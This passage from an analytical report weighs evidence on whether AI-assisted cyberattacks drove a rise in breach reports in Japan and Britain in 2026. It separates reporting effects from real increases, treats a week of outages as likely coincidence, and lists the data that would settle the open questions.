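The explanations can also combine. Without the unknown cases, the rise is 7.5-fold. If clustering had doubled the number of reports per attack and companies had become twice as likely to report, successful attacks would still have increased by a factor of 1.9. With the same change in companies' reporting but four times as many reports per attack, the factor would be 0.9, so attacks would not have risen. The number of reports per attack is the most important missing figure.

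### How officials judged AI's role in Japan

The National Cybersecurity Office considered it highly likely that attackers used AI to find targets or break in. According to 梅林, the office thought that attackers were combining several weaknesses that ordinary security tests had each rated fairly low-risk, and that large-scale attacks had become easier.

Both observations fit AI agents, which can keep trying many combinations of small flaws. But skilled people also combine small flaws, and ordinary programs have scanned the internet for weak websites for decades. The two articles on the office's statements don't describe a seized computer, logs from an AI company or a named program like Artex. The regulator's table has no column for AI, so the 830 reports are not a count of AI-assisted attacks, though *Double Trouble* introduces the surge by mentioning attacks "powered by AI tools".

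The timing is some indirect evidence that attacks really rose. Japan's reports climbed in September and jumped in October, about when the NCSC and the FBI say AI-assisted campaigns began. Cheap new attack software could explain a simultaneous rise in several countries. But publicity could also increase reporting in several countries at once, and without British or American counts, nobody can tell whether those countries had a similar increase to Japan's.

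### The outages of November 11 to 17

In the middle of this period, a string of failures showed how easily people suspect an attack without evidence of one. Within a week, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the aviation regulator caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or any link between the failures. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage.

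Five big failures in one week can happen by coincidence more often than people expect. Suppose that failures of this size happen independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of five or more in any particular week is about 1 in 270, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. People notice that week and forget the others, so the cluster looks like more than coincidence.

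AI may still have contributed indirectly, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. In September David Chismon, an NCSC official, had given the example of a patch that takes down a company's remote-access system. Martin reports him saying that some board members would see little difference between that and an attack. If organisations install three times as many urgent updates, and each is as likely as before to cause a serious outage, such outages triple without any attacker, and none of them would be an AI security incident.

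The main evidence that the outages were attacks was that they happened close together. An official denial within days of an outage can turn out to be wrong, but companies and agencies with access to the failed systems looked for an attack and did not find one. The Japanese breaches are better documented, since hundreds of companies reported intruders or signs of them to a regulator.

### How much of the rise is established

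Japanese companies reported far more breaches in October than in spring, and successful attacks on them very likely increased too. The figures are compatible with both a doubling and a sevenfold rise, so a single estimate would be misleading. In Britain, attackers certainly used AI-driven programs against real organisations. The NCSC's judgement that this became more common is credible, but the size of the increase is unknown, and nobody has measured the uplift in either country.

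Governments and companies already hold much of the data that could settle these questions:

| Open question | Data that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Did Japan's jump begin before the October warnings? | Daily counts of reports, with the date each break-in began |
| How many separate attacks caused the 830 reports? | The supplier and the way in for each report, with every attack counted once |
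| How many of Japan's breaches involved AI? | A forensic examination of a random sample, using a published rule for recognising AI |
| Did AI-assisted attacks in Britain rise, or only their recognition? | The NCSC's monthly totals, and a search of its cases from before September for traces of the same programs |
| Was the rise international? | Monthly breach reports from privacy regulators in Europe, where companies also have a legal duty to report |
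| Did AI make attackers more successful? | Attempts and successes by similar attackers with and without the programs |

The second question is probably the easiest to answer, because the regulator could ask each of the 830 companies whether its breach began at a supplier and, if so, which one.
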